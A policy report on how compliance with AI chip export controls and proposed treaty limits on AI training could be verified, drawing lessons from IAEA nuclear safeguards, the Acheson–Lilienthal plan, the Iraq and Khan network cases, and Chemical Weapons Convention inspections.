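# Verifying AI compute when the chips are sold commercially

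## What would a verification regime for AI chips have to check?

Compute verification means gathering evidence about AI chips and the work they do to judge whether a company or state is following a rule about them. The rule may be national, such as the US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, or international, such as a proposed treaty limit on training very large AI models. People who design such regimes often borrow from nuclear safeguards, which are the declarations, measurements and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. It is an open question whether such a system can work for goods that private firms buy, resell and rent to one another.

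### Chips and compute

A chip is a group of electronic circuits on a piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. An AI chip is specialised for training AI models or for running them after training, which is called inference. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes two main families. Graphics processing units (GPUs) grew out of hardware for drawing images and carry out many calculations in parallel. Nvidia dominates the GPU market. Google's Tensor Processing Units handle a narrower range of arithmetic.

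"Compute" can mean a rate or a total, and the difference matters for any rule. A chip like Nvidia's H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second. Ten thousand chips running at that speed for 100 days perform about 8.6 × 10^25 operations. A single chip would need more than 2,700 years to do the same work, so developers buy chips in bulk. According to IAPS, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on an estimated 10,000 chips and GPT-4 reportedly on 25,000 of a newer type. Nvidia now advertises systems that link hundreds of thousands of GPUs into what is effectively one computer.

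Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that an agreement can limit either operations per second or total operations. An inspector who knows the number and type of chips at a site can calculate the most operations it can perform per second. Checking a limit on the total also requires a record of how long the chips have run, because 2,500 chips running for 400 days can reach the same total as a larger group running for less time. American export rules rely mainly on a chip's specifications. Their central measure, total processing performance (TPP), multiplies a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the operation. A chip with a peak of 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 16,000, whether or not it is in use.

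### From designer to cloud customer

Nvidia designs its chips and pays other firms to make them. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung as the foundries that produce its wafers, the silicon discs that each carry many copies of a chip. SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply memory, and contractors such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble, test and package the final products. The foundry usually sends its finished wafers to a different plant, which cuts them into single chips, tests the chips and packages the ones that work. The H100's chip is packaged with stacks of fast memory. Chips first become separate objects that someone could number and track when the wafer is cut.

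A regime has to choose where along this line its accounts begin. The IAEA faced the same choice with nuclear material. According to its safeguards glossary, the full procedures under its standard agreements leave out mining and ore processing and start once the material is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched.

After packaging, the chip goes onto a circuit board, the board into a server and the server into a rack. Some buyers deal directly with Nvidia, while others buy from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, or from resellers supplied by a distributor. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) lists the documents that accompany this trade, many of which go to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on AI chips. The table shows a typical route, though an export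 can come before or after a resale.

| Step | Change of owner | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Design | None: no chip exists yet | Design files, which the designer shares with the foundry |
| Fabrication | Foundry supplies wafers to the designer's order | Foundry's quarterly reports to BIS on certain design customers |
| Packaging and assembly | Contractors work to the designer's order | Contractors' own production and test records |
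| First sale | Designer to server builder, distributor, cloud company or AI developer | Purchase order and invoice |
| Export | Not necessarily any | Licence, if the rules require one; electronic export filing; air waybill or bill of lading |
| Resale | Distributor to reseller, reseller to end customer, sometimes more | Each seller's own invoices |
| Installation | None | Warehouse receiving report; inventory log, if the operator keeps one |
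| Cloud rental | None: the customer buys computing time | Provider's customer and billing records |

Chip sales leave many records, but no single party holds all of them. There are only a few big distributors, but the resellers are numerous, small and spread around the world, and Avellar and Grunewald conclude that tracing every chip through all its sales would not be feasible. Even the designer cannot fully track its chips. Nvidia's *Segment Information* separates direct customers from indirect ones, and the company can only estimate how much of the data-centre revenue it books to customers headquartered in Taiwan is attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe. Its estimate for fiscal 2026 is 76%.

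Legal responsibility also weakens along the same route. Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells a chip on, unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert it. An exporter that sees warning signs in a transaction must ask about them, and BIS guidance forbids firms to avoid learning the answers. Foreign resellers are liable too, because under American law the restriction applies to the goods wherever they go. But proving a case against one may require company records and site visits in another country, which are hard to get without that country's help.

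The inventory log is the weakest entry in the table. Export filings show the total a buyer has received over the years, but not what is in the building today. Ordinary American record-keeping rules do not require an inventory log, although BIS does require one, with reports twice a year, from foreign data centres it has approved in advance under its "validated end user" scheme. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) proposes to address this with a registry that would give each advanced chip an identifier and track it from fabrication to destruction. It compares the registry to nuclear material accountancy, the bookkeeping at the core of IAEA safeguards.

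### Export controls, safeguards and treaty limits

Discussions of chip verification often conflate export controls, safeguards systems and treaty limits. An export control is a restriction that the seller's state places on sales. It binds the exporter and does not require the agreement of the buyer's government. Under a safeguards system, an outside body checks the declarations of whoever holds the goods, with the consent of the holder or its government. A treaty limit is a restriction that the parties agree to place on themselves.

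The nuclear field formally separates export controls, verification and promises not to build weapons. Supplier states coordinate their export policies in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and the IAEA takes no part in that work. The IAEA verifies what states have undertaken in their safeguards agreements. The promises not to build weapons are in treaties, such as the one for a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Central Asia. In practice these arrangements support each other. The Central Asian treaty requires its parties to have IAEA safeguards in force, and the Zangger Committee, another suppliers' body, lists items that its members export only if IAEA safeguards will cover the nuclear material involved. States can also accept safeguards without a treaty obligation, as the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers have done by offering some civilian facilities for IAEA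 safeguards.

Export controls are the only limits on AI chips now in force, and treaty limits are still proposals. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses a treaty proposal by Aaron Scher and colleagues, under which inspectors would locate a large fraction of the world's AI chips and then confirm that they are doing permitted work, such as running existing models, and not large-scale training. A safeguards body for chips would check compliance, but nobody has set one up.

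What counts as a breach depends on the arrangement being verified. A smuggled chip used to forecast the weather violates an export control but not a limit on AI training. The owner of a licensed chip, kept where the license requires, can start a training run that a treaty would forbid and still comply with the export rules. The verification tools overlap, however, and Avellar and Grunewald argue that methods built for export enforcement could later support an international agreement.

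### Correctness and completeness

A safeguards system starts from a declaration, which can include something false or leave something out. The IAEA bases its safeguards on an assessment of whether declarations are both correct and complete.

Suppose a company declares 10,000 chips in one data centre. An inspector can check that the declaration is correct by going there, counting the chips, and comparing their serial numbers with the list. But if the company keeps another 2,000 chips in a warehouse 200 kilometres away, the count will still match. To check that the declaration is complete, the inspector has to look for chips that aren't on any list, with no obvious place to start or point at which to stop.

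In states with comprehensive agreements, the IAEA looks for the removal of declared material, undeclared production at declared plants, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses much the same division for compute. Verifiers would have to establish that declared uses of AI chips comply with the rules, that the declared uses account for everything the known data centres did, and that no one has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. The framework covers only large-scale use, defined as thousands of AI chips working for several months.

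Verifiers have to account for new and old chips differently. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes from the factory to a monitored site, verifiers need to search for hidden stock only once, when the agreement begins. They have to identify chips sold before that date through owners' declarations or that search.

How sure a verifier must be depends on the rule. The IAEA offers "credible" assurance and concedes that absolute assurance is impossible. Avellar and Grunewald set a lower standard for export controls, counting a method as useful if it makes evasion more expensive. That standard is sensible where each diverted chip does a little harm, but it works poorly for a treaty limit on training, because a state could break the limit with one large enough undiscovered cluster.

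### Where, who holds, who uses, for what

Avellar and Grunewald sort the checks on exported chips into location, user and use. Because cloud companies rent out their chips, it helps to divide the user category into the party that holds the chip and the party that computes on it. A declaration about a chip then has to cover where it is, who holds it, who computes on it and what they use it for, and each of these entries can be incorrect or incomplete.

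Checks on where chips are and who owns them can miss who uses them. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, gained the use of about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. 3DTested's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes the arrangement as legal. INF Tech rents the chips, which sit in 32 server racks owned by an Indonesian company. (Each rack holds 72 GPUs, for a total of 2,304.) An inspector would have found the chips' location and ownership in order. Identifying INF Tech would have required checking who used the chips, and even that would not have shown what they computed.

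*Where the chip is* is the most physical of the four questions. Verifiers would check whether the declared chip is in the declared hall and, for completeness, whether the owner has other halls. *Who holds it* depends on company records, so a shell company can make a false answer look true, and an unreported resale makes an old answer incomplete. The cloud provider may know better than any government *who uses it*, but its customer list can still mislead if a tenant has taken the capacity on someone else's behalf.

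The hardest thing to check is what the chips were used for, since a chip looks the same after a forbidden training run as before it. Inspectors can test whether a site's declarations are complete by comparing the chip-hours it declared with the chip-hours it had available. A site with 1,000 chips has 720,000 chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its declared jobs account for 500,000, the other 220,000 were either idle or used for something undeclared. Nuclear law treats similar gaps severely. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, removing material from peaceful activities "for purposes unknown" counts as diversion, and the IAEA need not show that the aim was a weapon. The drafters of a chip agreement would have to decide whether to treat unexplained hours the same way. A strict rule would catch many honest operators, because chips also stand idle for ordinary reasons.

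### Commercial goods with lawful uses

The IAEA built its system for material that governments largely held, and it still deals with states that have signed agreements covering all the nuclear material on their territory. AI chips belong to cloud companies, AI developers, banks, universities and start-ups, none of which would be a party to a treaty. The chip trade is also very large. Nvidia alone took in $81.6 billion in the first quarter of its fiscal year 2027, 85% more than a year before (Nvidia, 2026).

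Nearly all of that trade serves purposes no government wants to forbid. Nvidia says its products support 6,000 applications, and mentions drug discovery, fraud detection and climate forecasting among the uses. Having a chip is therefore not evidence of wrongdoing. It is also unclear which chips a regime should cover. The American rules of October 2023 covered the RTX 4090, a gaming card, because it exceeded the performance thresholds. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer GPUs out of their analysis and say more research is needed on whether such chips could also be used for a violation.

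Compute looks easier to check than anything else that goes into an AI model. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and leave no large physical trace. Models are hard to inspect because methods for reading their inner workings cannot yet prove anything to a suspicious outsider. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives five reasons to focus on hardware: developers of the most advanced models need large amounts of it; it is physical and bulky enough to detect; suppliers can withhold it; its quantity and speed can be measured; and few companies make it or own much of it, with about 90% of the most advanced AI chips coming from TSMC.

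Power consumption also helps verification. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment to match, which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to find reliably. These advantages mostly apply to checking where the chips are and how many there are. They weaken if a rule can be broken with fewer chips, because the building that houses them is harder to tell apart from others.

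## Did nuclear safeguards depend on scarce material in government hands?

The governments that built the first atomic bombs believed rich uranium ore was scarce, and they tried and failed to buy up all of it. In 1946 the United States proposed to put the world's uranium under international ownership, and that failed too. The IAEA's safeguards came later, when uranium had turned out to be plentiful and private companies were beginning to own reactors and fuel. Safeguards have worked well for material that states declare, but they have failed to detect secret programmes, including one that bought much of its equipment through ordinary trade.

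### Buying up the ore

Before the Second World War there was little demand for uranium. Companies mined its ore mostly for the radium found nearby, which was used in cancer treatment and luminous paint, according to the National Park Service. A private company, Union Minière du Haut Katanga, owned one of the purest deposits in the world, the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo. The mine fell into disrepair after the radium market shrank in the 1930s.

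The bomb project made uranium ore strategically important. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up a joint purchasing body, the Combined Development Trust. *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs (Spaak) to the American Ambassador* (Spaak, 1944) set out Belgium's terms. Union Minière would deliver ore containing about 3.44 million pounds (1,560 tonnes) of uranium oxide. The United States and Britain also got first refusal on all the Congo's uranium until ten years after the contract ended, and on its thorium, a metal that a reactor can turn into bomb material. The mine stayed in private hands, and Belgium was to guarantee delivery and control any ore it kept.

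General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, wanted to secure a supply of uranium ore and to keep ore from the Soviet Union. The Nuclear Museum's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) describes a secret survey in which his staff went through tens of thousands of documents and gathered information on more than fifty countries. The Trust countries seemed to have a near-monopoly. Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, put their share of output at 97% among the countries then mining uranium.

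The same letter shows the limits of the 97% figure. Sweden held 40% of the large, lower-grade deposits ready for early development. Russia and Argentina held 65% of the poorer deposits that someone might mine regardless of cost. Groves saw no way to control the whole supply, but he thought the Soviet Union probably could not use its own ore "unless costs of production are completely disregarded".

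Stalin disregarded them. Soviet geologists prospected across the country while most of the early ore came from East Germany and Czechoslovakia. According to the Nuclear Museum, the mines were supplying enough ore for industrial-scale enrichment by 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Groves had measured the output of the mines then open, which was a poor predictor of how much ore a determined state could extract regardless of cost.

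### A plan to own it all

The most thorough early argument about verification also started from scarcity. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) advised a State Department committee under Dean Acheson. Historians usually call it the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Acheson and the consultants' chairman, David Lilienthal. Its first premise was that no natural material except uranium can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium is useful only to someone who already has uranium. The consultants wrote that protection would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. But uranium occurs in high concentrations only under special geological conditions, so a control body would have a limited area to watch.

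They first tried to design an inspection system, but gave up. The steps toward a power plant and a bomb are much the same, so inspectors would have to judge what the operator intended. A single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need an estimated 300 inspectors, who would check people as well as instruments. Inspectors would have to know as much as the engineers they were watching, and engineers that good would not want a career of looking for bad faith. Above all, rival states would fear each other's cheating, which would give them a reason to cheat first.

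The consultants proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, and run the mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium. States and companies could do research and operate reactors that posed little danger. The Authority's monopoly would make violations much easier to detect, because any uranium mine it didn't run would be a violation, whatever the ore was for. Barnard and colleagues thought it far easier to spot a prohibited operation than to catch unlawful activity within a permitted one.

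Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a version of the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission in June 1946 and insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The commission adopted its report on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. The Department of Energy judges that the plan had failed by early 1947.

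Scarcity had little to do with the Baruch Plan's failure. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts that Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb, and that Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, attacked the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet negotiator, was certain forty years later that Stalin would never have given up the bomb. The United States was still making bombs, and the Acheson–Lilienthal report had left open when it would stop.

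### Plentiful uranium and private owners

If the Authority had been created, its task would have grown every decade. The 2026 edition of the "Red Book", the standard survey of uranium supply, lists more than 8.1 million tonnes of identified uranium recoverable at up to $260 a kilogram. World Nuclear News' *Red Book confident on uranium resources to meet future growth* (2026) reports that this would cover even the highest forecast of demand to 2050. Mines produced 61,924 tonnes in 2024, enough to match the whole Congo contract of 1944 about every eight days. Kazakhstan, where Soviet geologists had found promising but remote deposits, was a close second to Canada in 2025 as a source of uranium for American and European utilities, according to World Nuclear News' *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation* (2026).

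In December 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology, and under the Atoms for Peace programme the United States supplied research reactors and fuel to dozens of countries in return for promises of peaceful use. The Soviet Union made similar offers to its allies. The IAEA opened in 1957 to promote nuclear energy and check that nobody used it for weapons. At first its inspectors covered only particular reactors. Baker (2023) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the system later grew from research reactors to all the nuclear facilities in a state. The main legal basis for that expansion was the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

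Companies were also becoming owners of reactors and fuel in the same years. US law had made the federal government the sole owner of fissionable material in 1946. Congress let private firms own reactors under licence in 1954 and the enriched fuel inside them in 1964. By 1 January 2025, 418 commercial reactors were operating and needed about 64,500 tonnes of uranium a year (Campbell 2026, *IAEA reports uranium resources adequate to meet growing nuclear fuel demand*). Investment funds that do not run reactors now own some uranium too, and they have added to the demand for stockpiles since 2005, according to UxC's market survey *Global Nuclear Fuel Inventories*.

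Safeguards cover privately owned material because each state with a safeguards agreement binds whoever holds the material on its territory. A utility's duty to keep records and admit inspectors comes from national law, usually through its operating licence. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the operator measures its material and keeps the ledger, a national authority checks the operator and reports to the IAEA, and the IAEA independently checks both. To protect trade secrets, the standard agreement lets a state request a separate accounting zone around a commercially sensitive process, so that inspectors can measure what goes in and what comes out.

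### The material balance

These accounting zones are called material balance areas. The operator must be able to measure everything that crosses the boundary of the area and, from time to time, everything inside it. The difference between what the books predict and what the operator finds is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a plant separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. It starts the year with 20 kg of plutonium in its tanks, receives 800 kg in used fuel and ships out 795 kg. According to its records, it should have 25 kg at the end of the year. The operator measures 22 kg, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg.

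Plutonium in solution sticks to pipes, and every measurement has some error, so 3 kg of material unaccounted for (MUF) need not mean theft. For a plant of this type, the IAEA expects the error in closing the material balance to have a standard deviation of about 1%. On 800 kg that is 8 kg, so a MUF of 3 kg is well within the expected error.

Inspectors also need to know how large a loss would matter. The IAEA's threshold is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for waste in manufacture. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. Highly enriched uranium is at least 20% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and its threshold is 25 kg of that isotope. Critics consider these figures too high, since the Nagasaki bomb held only about 6 kg of plutonium.

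In the example, one standard deviation of ordinary error equals one significant quantity. If inspectors raise an alarm only when the MUF exceeds about 13 kg, false alarms are limited to about one balance in twenty, but the removal of 8 kg would trigger an alarm only about a quarter of the time. At a plant ten times larger, the standard deviation would be 80 kg, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's measure. Closing the balance more often helps, but at large plants bookkeeping alone cannot give the IAEA the assurance it wants.

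Solid items are much easier to account for. A fuel assembly has a number and stays in one piece, so inspectors can count assemblies instead of weighing powder. In an area that holds only items, the MUF should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. Chips are also items, so a chip regime could keep more exact accounts than a plutonium plant. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, proposes a "hardware inventory report" for data centres, modelled on the list of material that nuclear facilities submit, but rates it as hard to introduce because no body has the power to demand one.

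Inspectors can be deceived even if they count every item correctly. The concealment methods in the IAEA's glossary include using dummy fuel assemblies and borrowing material from another facility during an inspection. Someone who owned two data centres could try the same with chips.

### Seals, cameras and deadlines

Inspectors cannot measure everything again each month, so they try to keep earlier measurements valid. After checking a container, they close it with a numbered seal that nobody can open without leaving traces. If the seal is intact at the next visit, they can assume the contents have not changed. In places where operators have to keep working, such as the pools where used fuel cools, cameras serve the same purpose by recording every movement between visits.

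How often the IAEA inspects nuclear material depends on how quickly a state could turn it into parts for a bomb. The agency's estimates assume the state has already built and tested everything else it needs.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb components | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
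| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Either of these in used fuel | Same as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

These goals concern detecting diversion, which the IAEA cannot stop. Its warning is useful only if other governments have time to act. The goals are more modest than those of 1946 and much cheaper to pursue. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, with fewer than 300 inspectors. Barnard and colleagues had expected a single diffusion plant to need about that many.

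### Why control moved away from ore

The quantities in the table are also why safeguards are light at the mine. Ten tonnes of natural uranium make one significant quantity, so mines produced about 6,200 significant quantities in 2024. Tracking each drum as closely as plutonium would take a huge effort for little gain, because natural uranium cannot explode. Only about 7 of every 1,000 of its atoms are uranium-235, so a bomb-maker has to enrich it, or else put it in a reactor to make plutonium and then reprocess the used fuel to extract the plutonium. Baker calls getting weapon-usable material the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon, and says design and assembly are simple by comparison.

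Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, compare the few states that could enrich or reprocess on an industrial scale with the few actors that have enough compute to build advanced AI models. They argue that the nuclear case was easier because reprocessing and enrichment to bomb grade have no peaceful purpose, which gives a hard line between civilian and military work. That overstates the contrast. France reprocesses used fuel commercially, and the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material. Making reactor fuel also completes most of the work of enriching uranium to bomb grade. To turn natural uranium into reactor fuel with 4% uranium-235, a plant has to remove about 825 of every 1,000 atoms. To reach 90%, it has to remove only about 167 more. The line between civilian and military work is therefore one of degree, and somebody has to keep checking it.

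Exporting states drew up lists of the equipment that needed safeguards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires its members to put safeguards on exports of nuclear material and of equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making it, but does not name the equipment. In 1971 a group of supplier states began meeting under a Swiss official, Claude Zangger, to work out what the phrase covered. The group, known as the Zangger Committee, published its "trigger list" in 1974.

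That May, India set off a nuclear explosion with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Neither India nor France, then a major exporter, had joined the treaty. The main suppliers, including France, started meeting in London the following year and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its 1978 guidelines went beyond the trigger list and asked members to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to anyone.

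### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked the reactor fuel at its Tuwaitha nuclear research centre. After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to reveal its weapons programmes. Inspectors with much wider powers then found a large, secret uranium enrichment programme, partly housed in buildings at Tuwaitha that earlier inspectors had never entered. Iraq had also extracted uranium from its own phosphate rock, so controlling the world's rich ore would have achieved little.

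The accounts for Iraq's declared fuel still balanced, but the safeguards were incomplete because nobody was looking for plants that Iraq had not declared. Barnard and colleagues had warned that inspectors cannot look for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of, but inspectors had heard of Iraq's main method, electromagnetic separation. The Manhattan Project had used it at Oak Ridge and later abandoned it as inefficient, and the officials who set export controls paid it little attention.

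The declared fuel was also at risk. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began preparing to take the highly enriched uranium from its research reactors and make a bomb before the inspectors noticed, but the Gulf War interrupted the work.

Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) treat the period before 1991 as a distinct stage in the history of safeguards. In 1993 the IAEA started a programme to check that declarations were complete as well as correct. This led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. Baker finds no known major failure by the system with the protocol in force. This record is encouraging but limited, because only a few attempts at serious violations are known and others may have gone undetected.

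### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan, along with knowledge of which firms made the parts. Pakistan then bought steel tubes, vacuum valves, pumps and electrical equipment from European companies. Much of this had ordinary industrial uses, and many of the sales were legal or close enough that officials allowed them. Export control lists covered centrifuges long before they covered all the parts.

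From the late 1980s, Khan and a group of middlemen sold the same technology to other countries, including Iran, North Korea and Libya. They had a factory in Malaysia make thousands of centrifuge components for Libya, and the company later said it had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. The parts travelled through Dubai, and neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In October 2003, American and British intelligence had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy, where officials removed containers of parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December. Libya had been under a comprehensive safeguards agreement the whole time, but the IAEA had not detected the purchases.

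The network succeeded for a time because each of its small, private transactions looked innocent on its own. It also depended on a change in technology. Barnard and colleagues observed in 1946 that enrichment plants were huge and consumed enormous amounts of power, but added that this was "not a law of nature". They were right, since a centrifuge plant can fit into an ordinary industrial building and draws far less electricity. Even so, Khan's customers had to assemble thousands of delicate machines and make them run, and Libya never managed it. Chip smuggling is easier because the chips work on arrival.

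### The conditions that safeguards relied on

Five conditions made nuclear safeguards work. Scarce ore was not one of them, and none of the five strictly required the state to own the material, although government control helped with some more than others.

Safeguards relied on having few producers of the critical form of nuclear material, separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Governments mattered most in keeping that number small. They built the first enrichment plants for weapons and kept the designs secret, and states still hold large stakes in the four groups that dominate commercial enrichment: Russia's Rosatom, China's CNNC, France's Orano and Urenco. Yet German utilities own a third of Urenco, whose European plants accept safeguards just as state-owned plants do. Producers stayed few because the technology was difficult, secret and subject to licensing. A government can impose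 secrecy and licensing on a private firm, though Khan, who worked for a subcontractor, did a great deal to undermine such controls.

Uranium and plutonium also give off radiation that inspectors can detect, and since the 1990s the IAEA has taken swabs inside plants to find particles that show what the operator has been enriching. Both methods work the same way whoever the owner is. Chips emit nothing comparable when they are switched off.

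Inspectors also knew roughly how much nuclear material was needed for a weapon. Critics dispute the figures, but the physics behind them does not change. Governments with weapons programmes had the knowledge to set the threshold, which did not depend on who owned the material. A treaty on AI training would need its own threshold, which would have to be revised as chips and training methods improved.

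The fourth condition was a reliable opening inventory. The MUF equation starts from the opening stock, so material left out at the start is missing from every later balance. Countries without a nuclear industry could start close to zero and record each delivery. Countries that already had one were harder to inventory. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 after secretly building and dismantling six bombs, and the IAEA had to reconstruct years of uranium production from the enrichment plant's records before it was satisfied. In North Korea in 1992, IAEA samples showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. State ownership probably helped in South Africa, where one public body ran the plant and had kept its logs. Private records could work as well if the law had required them from the start. For goods that thousands of firms have already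 bought and resold, many of those records may no longer exist.

Finally, governments consented to safeguards on the holders' behalf. By June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force with the IAEA, many of them partly because suppliers had made safeguards a condition of sale. Companies had to comply if they wanted a licence. But a government that consents can still withhold cooperation, and state ownership of the material doesn't prevent this. Iran's highly enriched uranium all belonged to the state. After military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that the agency's goal was to detect a diversion of such uranium within one month. In November, five months after the attacks, its director general was still asking for access to the uranium (IAEA, 2025).

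## Has verification ever worked for goods that companies make and trade?

Two earlier regimes tried to check what became of goods that private firms make and sell to ordinary customers. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, international inspectors visit commercial chemical plants, and the chemical industry helped write the rules. From the 1980s to the 2000s, the United States attached conditions and inspections to its exports of powerful computers. Officials made few of the required visits, and ordinary computers kept overtaking the models the rules covered.

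### Chemicals sorted by risk

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 member states and bans chemical weapons completely. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as making plastics or medicines, and keeps it in amounts consistent with that purpose. Intentions are hard to inspect, so the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) bases its routine checks on lists of chemicals and on tonnages.

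Three lists, called schedules, group chemicals by how useful they are for weapons and how much industry needs them. Schedule 1 contains the weapons themselves and their closest ingredients, which have almost no commercial use. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that industry uses in modest amounts, such as thiodiglycol, an ingredient of inks and dyes that can be turned into mustard gas in one reaction. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War. Manufacturers now use millions of tonnes of phosgene a year to make plastics.

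The rules also cover plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals, because their owners could convert the equipment. The threshold is lower for chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, since nerve agents and mustard gas contain those elements.

| Class | Examples | Yearly amount a site must declare | Yearly amount that opens it to routine inspection | Sales to non-members |
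|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | Over 100 g, for research and medical laboratories | Every declared site | Banned |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | Over 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Ten times the declaration threshold | Banned since 2000 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Over 30 tonnes | Over 200 tonnes | Allowed if the buyer's government certifies the end use |
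| Other organic chemicals | Methanol, many pesticides | Over 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Over 200 tonnes | No limit |

A plastics company that makes 25 tonnes of phosgene a year does not have to report it. At 100 tonnes the company must file a declaration, and at 300 tonnes it may also be inspected.

Companies send their declarations to a national authority, not directly to the OPCW. As with nuclear safeguards, each member passes its own law and sets up this authority. Britain's is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, whose *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* covers declarations, inspections and licensing. Members also report their national imports and exports of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, so the OPCW can compare one country's reported exports with another's reported imports. The two figures often differ,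 usually because the countries count in different ways.

### How the OPCW picks a plant

Members have declared roughly 5,000 industrial sites that are open to routine inspection. From 2014 to 2019 the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections every year: 11 at Schedule 1 facilities, 42 at Schedule 2 sites, 19 at Schedule 3 sites and 169 at other plants. The Covid-19 pandemic then cut the number sharply. The OPCW's *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons*, which covers 2025, again describes regular on-site work at industrial facilities around the world. The whole inspectorate has only about 100 people, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*

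The OPCW chooses Schedule 2 sites largely by risk. For Schedule 3 sites and other plants, it uses a random draw weighted by geography and by what it knows about the chemicals and equipment. Across these two groups, a country receives at most three inspections a year plus a number equal to 5% of its declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such sites therefore receives at most 8 inspections a year, and one with 1,000 sites receives at most 20, or 2% of them. Inspectors give these sites five days' notice and stay for up to 24 hours. They give Schedule 2 sites two days' notice and can stay for four days.

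A plant that makes unlisted chemicals has about a 4% chance of being inspected each year, since inspectors make 169 visits a year among a little over 4,000 such plants. If plants were chosen purely at random, two in three would go a decade without a visit.

### Managed access

Inspectors at a chemical plant need to find out whether the site matches its declaration and whether it is making Schedule 1 chemicals. Managed access is the set of rules that lets them do this without learning the company's secrets, such as its recipes, catalysts, yields and customer lists.

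The convention lists these measures most fully in its rules for challenge inspections, which one member can request against another. The host may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and control panels, and log off computers. It may let inspectors into a few rooms they pick at random instead of all of them. It may limit sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. If the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' question another way.

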